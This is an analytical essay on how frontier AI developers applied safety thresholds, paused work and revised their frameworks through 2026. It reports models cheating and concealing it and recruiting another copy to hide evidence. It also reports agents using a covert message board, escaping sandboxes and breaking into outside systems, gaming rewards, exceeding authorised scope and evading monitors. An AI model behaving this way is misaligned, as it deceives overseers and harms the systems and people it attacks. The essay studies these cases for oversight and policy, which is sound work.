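Researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Five tasks together modelled the work of producing a virus from its known genetic sequence. Seventy-seven participants, chosen at random, could use AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as the internet, and the other 76 had only the internet. The models ran without their usual safety classifiers. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each participant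 was in.

The main outcome was completion of the three central tasks. Four people with AI (5.2 percent) and five without it (6.6 percent) completed them, a difference that chance could easily produce.

This result is weaker evidence of safety than it looks, because so few people finished. Hong and colleagues planned the trial assuming that 18.8 percent of the internet group and 40.4 percent of the AI group would succeed. At the internet group's actual completion rate, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73 percent chance of detecting a tripling. The 36 percent figure works like a test's sensitivity, so failing to find a significant difference lowers the odds of a doubling, relative to no effect, by only about a third.

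Hong and colleagues therefore combined the evidence from all five tasks in a Bayesian analysis, which they had not planned. It suggested that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95 percent credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. AI may therefore have reduced the chance of success or more than doubled it, though the analysis gave an 85.5 percent probability that it helped. At 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, more people with AI than without it reached the step. People with AI also succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner.

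OpenAI's High threshold requires "meaningful" help for a novice, but OpenAI has not said how large an improvement counts as meaningful. If it means tripling the success rate on a typical task, the trial makes it unlikely that the models of mid-2025 provided meaningful help to users like these. If an improvement of a fifth is enough, the trial cannot determine whether they did. The trial also cannot show that AI-assisted novices have less than a 10 percent chance of success, the figure in Karnofsky's example, because 4 successes out of 77 are compatible with a true rate of about 1 to 13 percent. Participants are only loosely comparable to a real attacker, because they did not have to obtain materials or combine the tasks into one project, but also had far less time than the six months in Karnofsky's example.

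The trial can rule out very little about newer models, because the upper limit of 2.62 applies only to the models and users of that summer. Those models often gave wrong answers on one of the central tasks, and a later model that avoids those errors might help much more. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as an estimate of the worst-case risk from frontier models.

Better benchmark scores also don't necessarily mean that a model gives dangerous help. The models in the trial already did well on biology benchmarks, yet participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. If a 2026 model scores even higher, its developer would need a new trial to find out whether novices can get useful help from it.

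### Weak elicitation and models that recognise a test

Elicitation is the work of drawing out what a model can do, which includes choosing good prompts, suitable tools and a large enough computing budget. Weak elicitation can make testers miss a dangerous model, and Anthropic found it in some of its early tests. Users can also fail to draw out an ability. In the biology trial, 40 percent of the people with AI never uploaded an image for the model to examine. But heavier users did no better at growing cells, so more use would not necessarily have helped.

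Testers sometimes limit a model on purpose. When AISI estimates time horizons for shorter cybersecurity tasks, it allows only 2.5 million tokens per task so that it can compare models over time. Without this limit, the latest models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a horizon. GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks every time under the limit, and solved the sixth every time without it. A fixed limit is reasonable for measuring a trend, but a developer that used the resulting estimate to judge whether its model had crossed a threshold would underestimate the model.

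Buffers depend on the trend, which is itself uncertain. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon doubled every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened its estimate to 4.7 months, and the next two models exceeded that trend. A developer that tests every three months could set its alert level as high as 77 percent of the danger level under the first estimate, but only 64 percent under the second.

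METR tries to reduce the elicitation problem by first adjusting its agent software on a separate, smaller set of tasks, and by checking after the test whether the model had enough tokens. These steps make it less likely that the test will miss a capability, but they cannot rule out that someone else could get better performance from the model.

A model that recognises it is being tested might also deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities, or behave well only while it expects someone to be watching. METR observed Sol reasoning about the test environment and showing considerable awareness of its situation. This does not show that Sol held back, and its cheating risked making it look more capable than it was.

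Sol cheated and concealed what it had done, but OpenAI noticed and reported incidents of this kind. METR found this somewhat reassuring, because it thought OpenAI would probably also detect something worse, such as a systematic attempt to gain power. METR said it might worry more about a future model that misbehaved much less, because that model might have learned to avoid detection. One of the incidents OpenAI reported already involved attempts to have another copy of the model conceal evidence.

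A clean test result is hard to interpret because it could mean that training has fixed the problem or that it has taught the model to hide it. A rule that treats every clean result as permission to proceed would not distinguish the two. OpenAI can apply its framework's rule for models that deliberately underperform only if it notices the underperformance. METR thinks outsiders cannot check for hidden misbehaviour in an ordinary pre-release test, because they would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

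### Two measures of automated research

METR got unusually deep access at Anthropic in the autumn of 2026 to study the pace of research there. Anthropic's threshold for automated research depends on that pace, because a model crosses it only if AI doubles the rate at which models' abilities improve.

In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced an index of how much of the company's AI research Claude performs. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that the scale runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. Claude "leads" a piece of work if it can complete most of the work from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude led 26 percent of the work in August, up from less than 1 percent in February, but was not fully autonomous in any of the work Anthropic measured.

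Anthropic said in its August Risk Report that AI had made its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe the work was going twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). In September, it estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times for Claude Opus 5.5, the blogger thezvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

The two indicators can both be right. Suppose Claude's 26 percent of the work used to take 26 percent of the time and now takes none. If nothing else changed, the other 74 percent would take as long as before, and research would go only 1.35 times as fast. To double the speed, AI would have to cut the total time in half. It could do that without leading more projects, for example by helping with the rest of the work. It could also lead far more projects without doubling the speed, if researchers had to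 wait for computing power.

The index therefore can't show whether a threshold about speed has been crossed. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that such measurements have no standard method and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work is risky.

Staff estimates are no better at showing that a threshold has been crossed. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic employees estimated in informal polls that the company's latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. METR regarded this as very weak evidence, partly because an individual's gain does not speed up the whole company by the same amount. METR (2026) had already criticised the staff survey in Anthropic's February case about automated research for its small sample and the way it framed its questions.

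More direct evidence came in November, when METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025 (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times). The estimate followed 11 weeks of work with internal data and staff interviews. On Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores, the speed-up was 1.9 times (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Anthropic had reported 1.7 times with its Haiku 5.5 model. METR's figure was higher because it included models Anthropic had not yet released, so an estimate from public models alone would have missed part of the acceleration.

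The best estimate is very close to the threshold, and whether it counts as a crossing depends on how one reads the rule. METR attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI, though with great uncertainty. If only that part counts, the estimated speed-up falls from 1.9-fold to about 1.7-fold, with an interval of roughly 1.4 to 2.4. The baseline also matters, because Anthropic's threshold refers to the pace of 2018 to 2024, whereas METR used a later period and warned that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. The benchmarks also favour tasks that are easy to check, so they may exaggerate real progress.

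In July, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 5 did not cross the threshold. After the November report, Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that the threshold seemed to have been crossed already, as quoted by thezvi. METR also concluded that Anthropic's public August report had understated the acceleration at the time, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

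Outsiders can't easily resolve the disagreement, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks, including where the company stood in relation to its policy.

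## What developers did when a threshold was reached or an incident occurred

Between May 2025 and November 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed at least a dozen decisions, each made by the company itself, to add safeguards, hold back a model or stop work because of a severe risk.

| Date | Who decided, and what | Did a rule written beforehand require it? | How long it lasted | Stated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
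| May 2025 | Anthropic: stricter safeguards for Claude Opus 4 | Yes, because Anthropic could not rule out a crossing | No end date | No figure |
| July 2025 | OpenAI: High rating in biology for ChatGPT agent | Yes, once OpenAI applied the rating | No end date | No figure |
| February 2026 | OpenAI: High rating in cybersecurity for GPT-5.3-Codex | Yes, once OpenAI applied the rating | No end date | No figure |
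| April 2026 | Anthropic: Claude Mythos Preview for selected users only | No | No end date | No figure |
| April 2026 | Anthropic: freeze on changes to training environments | No | About a month | No figure |
| April 2026 | Anthropic: staff moved to security, most new product features on hold | No | Until early summer for most teams | About 150 product engineers reassigned |
| July–August 2026 | OpenAI: pause in reinforcement learning after the Hugging Face incident | No | Two weeks; largest run held until 28 August | Great cost and delays, no figure |
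| August 2026 | OpenAI: parts of Astra's development and release held back | Yes, on a precautionary reading | 7 August to 3 September, in stages | Monitoring worth about 20 percent of the computing monitored |
| August 2026 | Anthropic: pause in cyber evaluations and higher-risk training environments | No | Several weeks, longer for some environments | No figure |
| September 2026 | OpenAI: pause in frontier training and internal use | Only for the run that broke the rules | 11 days | No figure |
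| September 2026 | OpenAI: GPT-6.1 Astra shelved | Unclear | No end date | A planned launch |
| November 2026 | Anthropic: delay in pretraining its next model | No | At least six weeks | Six weeks in the race; over 100 staff moved |

### Safeguards for models that might be dangerous

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards against help with biological and similar weapons. It classified the model as needing them as a precaution, which its policy at the time required. Two months later, OpenAI took a similar precaution with ChatGPT agent, which can carry out tasks on a computer. It rated the agent High in biology without definitive evidence that the agent would meaningfully help a novice.

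Neither company reported a delay, probably because much of the work was already done. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that in June 2025, as its models approached the High threshold for biology, the company described how it was strengthening safeguards and expanding its tests. The threshold changed what people did before any model reached it, which is the kind of effect Kydland and Prescott thought a commitment needed to have.

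Developers give up little by classifying a model as a precaution when the safeguards exist and they can sell the model with them. But then nobody has to find out whether the model was dangerous. The laboratory trial with novices, which used models from the same summer, couldn't establish this either.

OpenAI first applied the High rating in cybersecurity to GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, and again called the rating a precaution. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing the model without the protections against misalignment that the *Preparedness Framework* requires at that level. OpenAI denied this, arguing that the framework requires them only if a model with High cyber ability can also work on its own for long periods, which it did not think this model could do.

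Anthropic's restriction of Claude Mythos Preview was more drastic than any of these, since most customers could not use the model at all. Anthropic gave up those sales because it was worried about the model's ability to find and exploit software flaws, although no threshold in its policy required the restriction.

### Astra, from "cannot rule out" to release

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out a Critical cyber ability in Astra. It had reached this conclusion the night before, based on a few days of internal tests and expert opinion. It published no scores. OpenAI paused the Astra work that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, such as isolated test environments and better protection of the weights, and continued the rest.

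Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described the slowdown as required by the *Preparedness Framework*. That is roughly right, but the requirement applies to a model that "reaches" the Critical threshold, and OpenAI had not yet decided that Astra did. The slowdown was also milder than the halt in development that the framework requires.

On 18 August a significant number of Astra workloads were still on hold, and OpenAI was moving safety and alignment work to the secured environments first. It was also holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run, for future versions of Astra. Cyber ability was only one of the reasons. The journalist Alex Heath (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told him the company was studying "various degrees of misalignment". OpenAI restarted the run on 28 August, after putting new safety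 and security requirements in place. It described the requirements only in general terms, so outsiders could not check whether the run met them.

On 1 September OpenAI declared Astra Critical and published some of its evidence. Astra had scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, but OpenAI was concerned that the model might have seen the answers in training. It built a second test from 20 serious and more recent flaws in V8, the program that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol on this test, and it also found and used two previously unknown flaws. Experts then had Astra attack a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. It built an attack that escaped the browser's sandbox and ran commands on the underlying computer, and it found a way to get from an ordinary account to full control of the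 operating system.

OpenAI declared the model Critical, although the first condition in its definition requires "many hardened real-world critical systems" and a browser and an operating system arguably don't meet it. Vague wording can lead to a stricter decision as well as a laxer one.

By then, though, the decision no longer disrupted OpenAI's work much. In the same announcement, OpenAI concluded that Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. It had restarted the big run four days before the announcement, and it began rolling Astra out to selected customers two days after it. OpenAI never had to impose the framework's full halt, because it made the classification and approved the safeguards at the same time.

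I don't think this order of events is suspicious in itself, because a precautionary approach is meant to put protections in place while the answer is uncertain.

The developer also chooses when to classify the model, so one that always waited until its safeguards were ready would always appear to comply.

The evidence on the safeguards is harder to judge than the evidence on the ability. In tests of attempts to trick the models into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests and Sol refused 59 percent. Requests the models didn't refuse would still have to get past OpenAI's automated filters. OpenAI also ran baited tests, based on the Hugging Face incident, to see whether a model would attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing its task. Sol tried to in 56 percent of these tests and Astra in none. Astra's result is encouraging, but it can't rule out rare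 lapses, which matter because developers run evaluations many thousands of times.

Outsiders could check little of this before the release. The maintainers of the affected software could confirm the two new flaws once OpenAI had reported them, and customers could later try the refusals. But nobody outside OpenAI could rerun the internal test or inspect the training environment, and OpenAI restricted Astra's most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers. *Path to Astra* contains no findings from the promised outside tests, and OpenAI did not disclose what its Safety Advisory Group had recommended. OpenAI announced that the safeguards were sufficient while a new round of attacks on them was still under way.

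### The decisions behind the Hugging Face incident

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the decisions made before and after the break-in at Hugging Face. An internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release, comparable in scale to Sol, was mainly responsible for the break-in, and Astra played no part in it.

OpenAI was running cybersecurity evaluations without the safeguards that protect its public models, because it wanted to see the models' full ability. It also had not extended its monitoring of the models' reasoning to these evaluations. In late May, one of its teams noticed that an agent was using an improvised message board and had reached the internet without permission. The leaders who handled the next warning did not know about the message board.

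That warning came on 4 July, when the agents' activity knocked out an internal server. Security staff opened an incident the next day, closed a known weakness and rebuilt the server, and the evaluations resumed. By 8 July agents were back on the internet, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI's own security alert came on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion. OpenAI then began to stop the evaluation runs, and it made its involvement public on 21 July.

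OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in. This estimate may be too favorable, because OpenAI used what it learned from the incident to improve its monitors. The restart in early July is harder to excuse as bad luck, because the company had evidence from May that the problem was wider than one faulty server, but that evidence did not reach the people deciding whether to resume.

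Once OpenAI understood what had happened, it stopped its frontier models from running in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then reviewed each kind of work separately before allowing that work to resume. It locked away the research model's weights and promised clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern, who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it.

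The best-known response was the two-week pause in reinforcement learning, which OpenAI explained in different ways. Fortune (2026) reported the company's statement that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", and noted that OpenAI's framework had committed it to pausing at the Critical threshold. But in a separate statement, OpenAI presented the pause as a response to the incident and an example of its general commitment to slow or stop when it cannot make a system safe enough. The dates support the second account. On 18 August, OpenAI described the pause as something it had already done. If the pause was over by then, it must have begun by 4 August, before OpenAI reached its conclusion about Astra.

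### Whether the written thresholds covered the tests

OpenAI's thresholds may have governed releases while the harm came from activity that the thresholds did not cover. OpenAI's statements partly support this interpretation. It wrote in August that it needed a broader approach, "one that builds on and extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework". It also said it had concentrated its monitoring on internal deployments and frontier training runs, which it considered the riskiest work, and had left out some other runs with tools.

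However, OpenAI already had relevant written rules. It had rated Sol, whose agents took part in the incident, High in cybersecurity, and that rating carries duties before large-scale internal deployment, though it is debatable whether an evaluation counts as internal deployment. OpenAI had also published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers loss of control, and it had a response plan for AI safety incidents. In the sentence about extending beyond the framework, OpenAI was referring to future, more capable models, not admitting that the old text had overlooked this danger.

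OpenAI's documents seem to have covered the danger, but they did not lead anyone to stop in time. A capability threshold specifies what the developer should do after a test shows that a model is dangerous, but it gives no protection during the test. The test may be the most dangerous moment, because the developer has to remove safeguards to avoid underestimating the model's capabilities.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three cases in which Claude models broke into real computer systems, and a fourth in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a test by AISI. In all four, testers had deliberately switched off the cyber safeguards. Anthropic had spent months hardening its own systems, but admits that this work did not adequately cover evaluations, especially those run by third parties.

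It now asks outside testers who run cyber evaluations to verify beforehand that the test environment is sealed and the task is solvable, tell the model what it may not touch, and monitor the run in real time. OpenAI's experience supports checking that tasks are solvable. Its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the evaluation behind the Hugging Face incident, and 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board were among those 198.

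### Anthropic's less public pauses

After the July incidents, Anthropic paused external cyber evaluations of unreleased models and, briefly, internal ones. It also paused higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. Anthropic told Axios that it needed the time to install real-time monitoring and harden its sandboxes (*Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, 2026). By 31 August, both kinds of evaluation and most of the training had resumed, but some environments remained paused pending a manual review or a better monitor.

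The public learned of these pauses only on that day. Less than two weeks earlier, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) had reported Anthropic's claim that its guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. Anthropic's own pause lasted several weeks, so it had probably begun by then. The claim may still have been fair, because OpenAI's pause was broader. But Heath, writing on 21 August, could only guess whether Anthropic had better-aligned models, weaker models or problems it had not discussed.

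Anthropic disclosed earlier decisions in the same post. In February it discarded three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview after the model began to game its rewards, for instance by adding excessive caveats to look honest. In April it froze all changes to its training environments for about a month. It had been producing environments faster than it could check them, and some runs had accidentally trained on the model's private reasoning, which might teach a model to hide its reasoning. During the freeze Anthropic flagged more than 10 percent of the environments and reinstated them only after repairs.

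Also in April, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and stopped work on most new product features. Each team had to meet strict exit criteria before returning to its old job. Unusually, the company decided at the start what would end the pause. The criteria are not public, so outsiders can't tell how demanding they were.

### The September pause and GPT-6.1 Astra

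After the incident of 20 September, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models, although the 30-minute rule covered only the run in which an agent had reached an outside chatbot. OpenAI resumed both activities on 1 October, after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

During the pause, OpenAI set teams of AI agents to break out of its research environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws, escaped from sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI repaired the weaknesses and was somewhat reassured that it found no easy route to the internet that agents could use while hiding from its monitors. The results also cast doubt on the work done during the summer's two-week pause, when OpenAI had hardened and attacked these same environments,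 because agents could still escape a few weeks later.

OpenAI announced the restart on 23 October, three weeks after it happened. The day before, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had published weaknesses from a pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents keep hundreds of actions unmonitored. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but that the two organisations had not verified the repairs.

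OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra while the pause was still in force. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* dates the halt to 28 September and attributes it to concerns among OpenAI's researchers. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

OpenAI said it needed to balance the model's capability against its unauthorised behaviour, which sounds more like a judgement about one product than a response to a threshold. The decision could still have applied the *Preparedness Framework*. If OpenAI considered the model Critical, like its predecessor, it could not release the model until safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk, and a model that exceeds its authority might well fail that standard.

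### A delay without an incident

On 30 November Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, so this pause came much earlier in a model's development than the others. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the passage. Amodei said Anthropic had "recently" decided to require a higher standard of alignment and security than it then met, and needed at least six weeks to improve both. He said no incident had prompted the delay.

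In February, Anthropic had given up its firmer pledge to pause, and it raised the standard shortly before applying it, so the delay was not the result of a tripwire. In the same month as the delay, METR published its estimate that Anthropic's progress had doubled, but Amodei did not connect the two.

Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that Anthropic moved more than 100 technical employees to safety work, including people from pretraining and reinforcement learning. Gangwar (2026), in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*, adds that the company found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems and may extend the delay if it is not satisfied by January. Amodei called six weeks very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart; a delay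 of that length would give up half of a three-month lead.

That depends on whether the company would otherwise have been ready to start. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic might have finished pretraining one set of models and be using the time and computing power for their later training, as it would have done anyway. Another commenter replied that someone would expose such a public deception.

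Outside evaluators who work within the company could give a better answer. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic has begun working with such embedded evaluators, whom it promised access similar to an employee's. But the blogger thezvi argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has fully kept this promise, partly because both want to protect their intellectual property.

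Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, had made a more general objection in September, telling Fortune (2026) that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" and "not just ad hoc decisions to slow down". Anthropic did give dates when it announced its later delay, but a rival could not have predicted the delay from anything Anthropic had written.

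### What can be learned from counting the stops

Four of the twelve decisions in the table followed from a written threshold. In three of those, the company released the model with extra safeguards, and in the fourth, Astra, it held back work. Incidents led companies to stop work or a release in three cases. Companies made another four decisions as a precaution, when no threshold or incident required them to act. GPT-6.1 Astra could belong with these or with the threshold cases.

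In these cases, developers mostly added protections when a threshold was reached, and the broadest halts followed incidents. But the sample is small and covers only two companies. The classification of some cases is also debatable. For example, Anthropic's freeze in April would count as a response to an incident if accidental training on a model's reasoning is considered one.

The count is even less informative about how often companies follow their rules. A company that holds back a model has a reason to announce it, but one that wrongly judges a model to be below a threshold releases it, and the release looks like any other. The table could look the same even if developers had missed half of the thresholds they should have acted on.

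Possible breaches have come to light in different ways. Anthropic reported its own late tests in 2024. A watchdog could challenge the release of GPT-5.3-Codex because OpenAI had published both the rating and the rule. Doubts about Anthropic's threshold for automated research came from METR's access to internal data. Even incidents can stay hidden for a while. KTVU reports that Google's Gemini broke into three companies during a test in May 2026, and that Google disclosed this in September, after an inquiry from the Wall Street Journal.

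Restraint can be just as hard to see. A count taken in June 2026 of the times developers had stopped work would have missed Anthropic's discarded training, its freeze and its reassigned engineers, which the company did not disclose until the end of August. Such a count also leaves out any danger that a company avoided by preparing early, as OpenAI did for biology in June 2025. If a threshold worked perfectly, safeguards would be ready on time and there would be no pause to record.

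## How competition has changed the rules

Developers have also rewritten the rules themselves. Readers can compare old and new editions of a safety framework to see which promises the company gave up, and when. Anthropic has the longest series of editions. It revised its policy eight times between September 2023 and July 2026, and usually gave a reason in its change log.

### Anthropic's pledge before 2026

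In its first policy, Anthropic promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever it could not keep up with its safety procedures. It called its most demanding requirements "difficult, binding constraints" and thought they might matter within a year or two. Anthropic told the British government that it was adopting the policy "unilaterally".

There was one exception for other developers' conduct. Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, that Anthropic might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency". Their example is a clearly bad actor scaling so recklessly that it would probably cause an imminent global catastrophe unless stopped.

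Anthropic groups its safeguards into numbered levels. In 2023 its models needed level 2, and it was still preparing level 3.

| Edition | Loosened or dropped | Tightened or added | Reason Anthropic gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Automatic level 3 for early signs of self-replication; preset tests; sixfold buffer | Anthropic must show that a model is well below each threshold | Early thresholds were provisional and testing was immature |
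| 2.1, March 2025 | Promise to define the next level's tests in advance | Threshold for helping state weapons programmes | Abilities do not arrive in neat levels |
| 2.2, May 2025 | Level 3 protection against insiders with access to the weights | Nothing | Theft by insiders adds little risk |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Pledge to pause; its own obligation to meet higher levels | Risk Reports, roadmap, some outside review | Other developers' conduct; fixed lists were too rigid |
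| 3.1 to 3.4, April to July 2026 | Narrower threshold for automated research; fewer staff see full reports | Trust approves outside reviewers; Anthropic discloses redactions | Mostly clarification and confidentiality |

Anthropic had weakened its pledge to pause well before removing it. By version 2.2, if a model needed level 3 safeguards that were not ready, Anthropic's chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy could approve interim measures, such as blocking some of the model's answers. These had to give the same assurance as the level 3 safeguards. If they failed, Anthropic would withdraw the model or delete its weights, which it expected to happen rarely. It would pause training on a new model only once that model was at least as capable as the one that still lacked the required security.

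The exception for other developers had also grown, and no longer required an emergency. From version 2.0, Anthropic might lower its required safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection, and this posed a serious risk to the world. If Anthropic lowered them, it would have to acknowledge the overall risk, including its own share, and press the US government to regulate.

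### Two changes before Claude Opus 4

In 2023 Anthropic promised to define its level 4 tests before training any model that needed level 3. It withdrew the promise on 31 March 2025, arguing that it made more sense to reconsider the whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. Less than two months later, Claude Opus 4 became the first model to trigger level 3. The post *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* appeared the day TIME revealed this. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic never clearly defined the level 4 standards.

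The other change came on 14 May, shortly before Anthropic announced the model. Level 3 security was supposed to stop most attackers from stealing a model's weights. The previous version had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Version 2.2 excluded all sophisticated insiders. Anthropic defined these as people who have standing access to systems that process the weights or can request temporary access, so the standard did not cover theft by ordinary employees with those permissions.

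Anthropic argued that the level 3 weapons threat came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model. It thought these people were more likely to get one through a universal jailbreak (a technique that defeats the safeguards for everyone) than through theft, and that few employees could steal the weights. This is reasonable, but one employee who published the weights would give everyone an unguarded model. The argument depends on how unlikely such a theft is, and the change log gives no estimate.

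Anthropic changed the standard just before it took effect, which looks bad but doesn't prove that it was trying to avoid a delay. Karnofsky, who by then worked at Anthropic, later said that staff had disagreed about what level 3 security meant. Some thought it required protection against theft by technical employees with authorised access to the weights, which he considered unrealistic in the time available. Others had always understood it more narrowly. If he is right, Anthropic was partly settling an old ambiguity, though it chose the easier reading.

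### What version 3.0 removed, kept and added

In version 3.0, Anthropic separated what it would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. For example, if a model can help an expert team make new and far worse biological weapons, Anthropic promises protections at least as strong as its current ones, extended to more uses. It recommends that the industry go further and make a strong argument that even well-resourced attackers would be unlikely to misuse or steal the model. That would probably mean security close to level 4 on the research institute RAND's scale, a level Williams and Freund describe as protection against theft by states.

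At the threshold for automated research, the recommendations cover malicious insiders, including the company's chief executive. Nine months earlier, Anthropic had excluded employees with access to the weights from the threats covered by its own level 3 standard. The two documents don't contradict each other, because they address different dangers, but Anthropic has not promised to meet the stricter standard.

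Anthropic kept its level 3 protections, the officer who oversees the policy, anonymous reporting of violations, and a yearly outside check on whether it follows its procedures. It added the Risk Reports and the roadmap, a category for sabotage by AI systems, and coverage of some models that only its staff use. An outside reviewer must examine a Risk Report if it covers a "highly capable" model and Anthropic has redacted it heavily.

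The new edition also dropped radiological and nuclear weapons and no longer mentioned cyber operations, which Anthropic had been assessing without a formal threshold. Williams and Freund found no explanation and suggest that Anthropic may have decided these risks were unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Two months later, in April 2026, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from most customers because of what it could do with software flaws.

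If Anthropic decides to go ahead partly because other developers' models already make the world dangerous, it must compare its abilities and safeguards with theirs and describe what it has done to encourage regulation. When this argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the Risk Report. This gives the trust something close to a veto in those cases, but the company's executives judge how large a role the argument played.

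### When Anthropic would still delay

Appendix A of version 3.0 sets out what Anthropic will do in three situations involving competitors.

Anthropic will delay development and deployment if it is in the lead, meaning that it has developed, or is about to develop, a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It must then make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and the delay lasts until it can do so or no longer believes it has a significant lead. "Highly capable" currently means past Anthropic's threshold for automated research. Anthropic does not define "soon" or "significant" in months.

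Anthropic will also delay if its competitors are careful and it is not. This commitment applies only if Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model, or soon to have one, can make a strong safety argument. Anthropic must then match or exceed their overall protection. The obligation does not apply if even one competitor is careless or Anthropic knows too little about it. With four competitors and an independent 80 percent chance of getting strong evidence about each, Anthropic would have strong evidence about all four only 41 percent of the time.

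The remaining promise is that if a competitor adopts a particular safeguard that is significantly better, and Anthropic could do the same at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it. Anthropic does not have to delay anything while it does so.

Suppose Anthropic finishes a highly capable model when one rival is three months behind and secretive about its safeguards. Anthropic would have no clear lead and couldn't show that all its rivals are careful, so neither duty to delay would apply. The pressure to launch is strongest in this case, and the case is a likely one, since Amodei has said that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

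Version 2.2 required precautionary classification when Anthropic could not show that a model was well below a threshold, so uncertainty led to more caution. Under Appendix A, uncertainty about where competitors stand instead leaves Anthropic with no duty to delay. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in, and promises to use its best judgement.

In April 2026, Anthropic made explicit that it could still pause in other cases and said it would "strongly consider" doing so. It apparently used this freedom for the November delay.

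### What OpenAI and Google DeepMind say about rivals

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) allows the company to adjust its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that the risk landscape has changed. It must also publicly acknowledge the adjustment, judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and still keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the rival's.

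| Edition | What a rival must have done | What the developer may then do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | Scaled so recklessly that a global catastrophe is imminent | Loosen its restrictions |
| Anthropic, 2024 to 2025 | Passed a threshold, or come close, without equivalent safeguards | Lower its required safeguards |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | Adjust its requirements, on four conditions |
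| Anthropic, February 2026 | Nothing in particular, if the race is close and some rival may be careless | Continue without meeting its recommendations for the industry |

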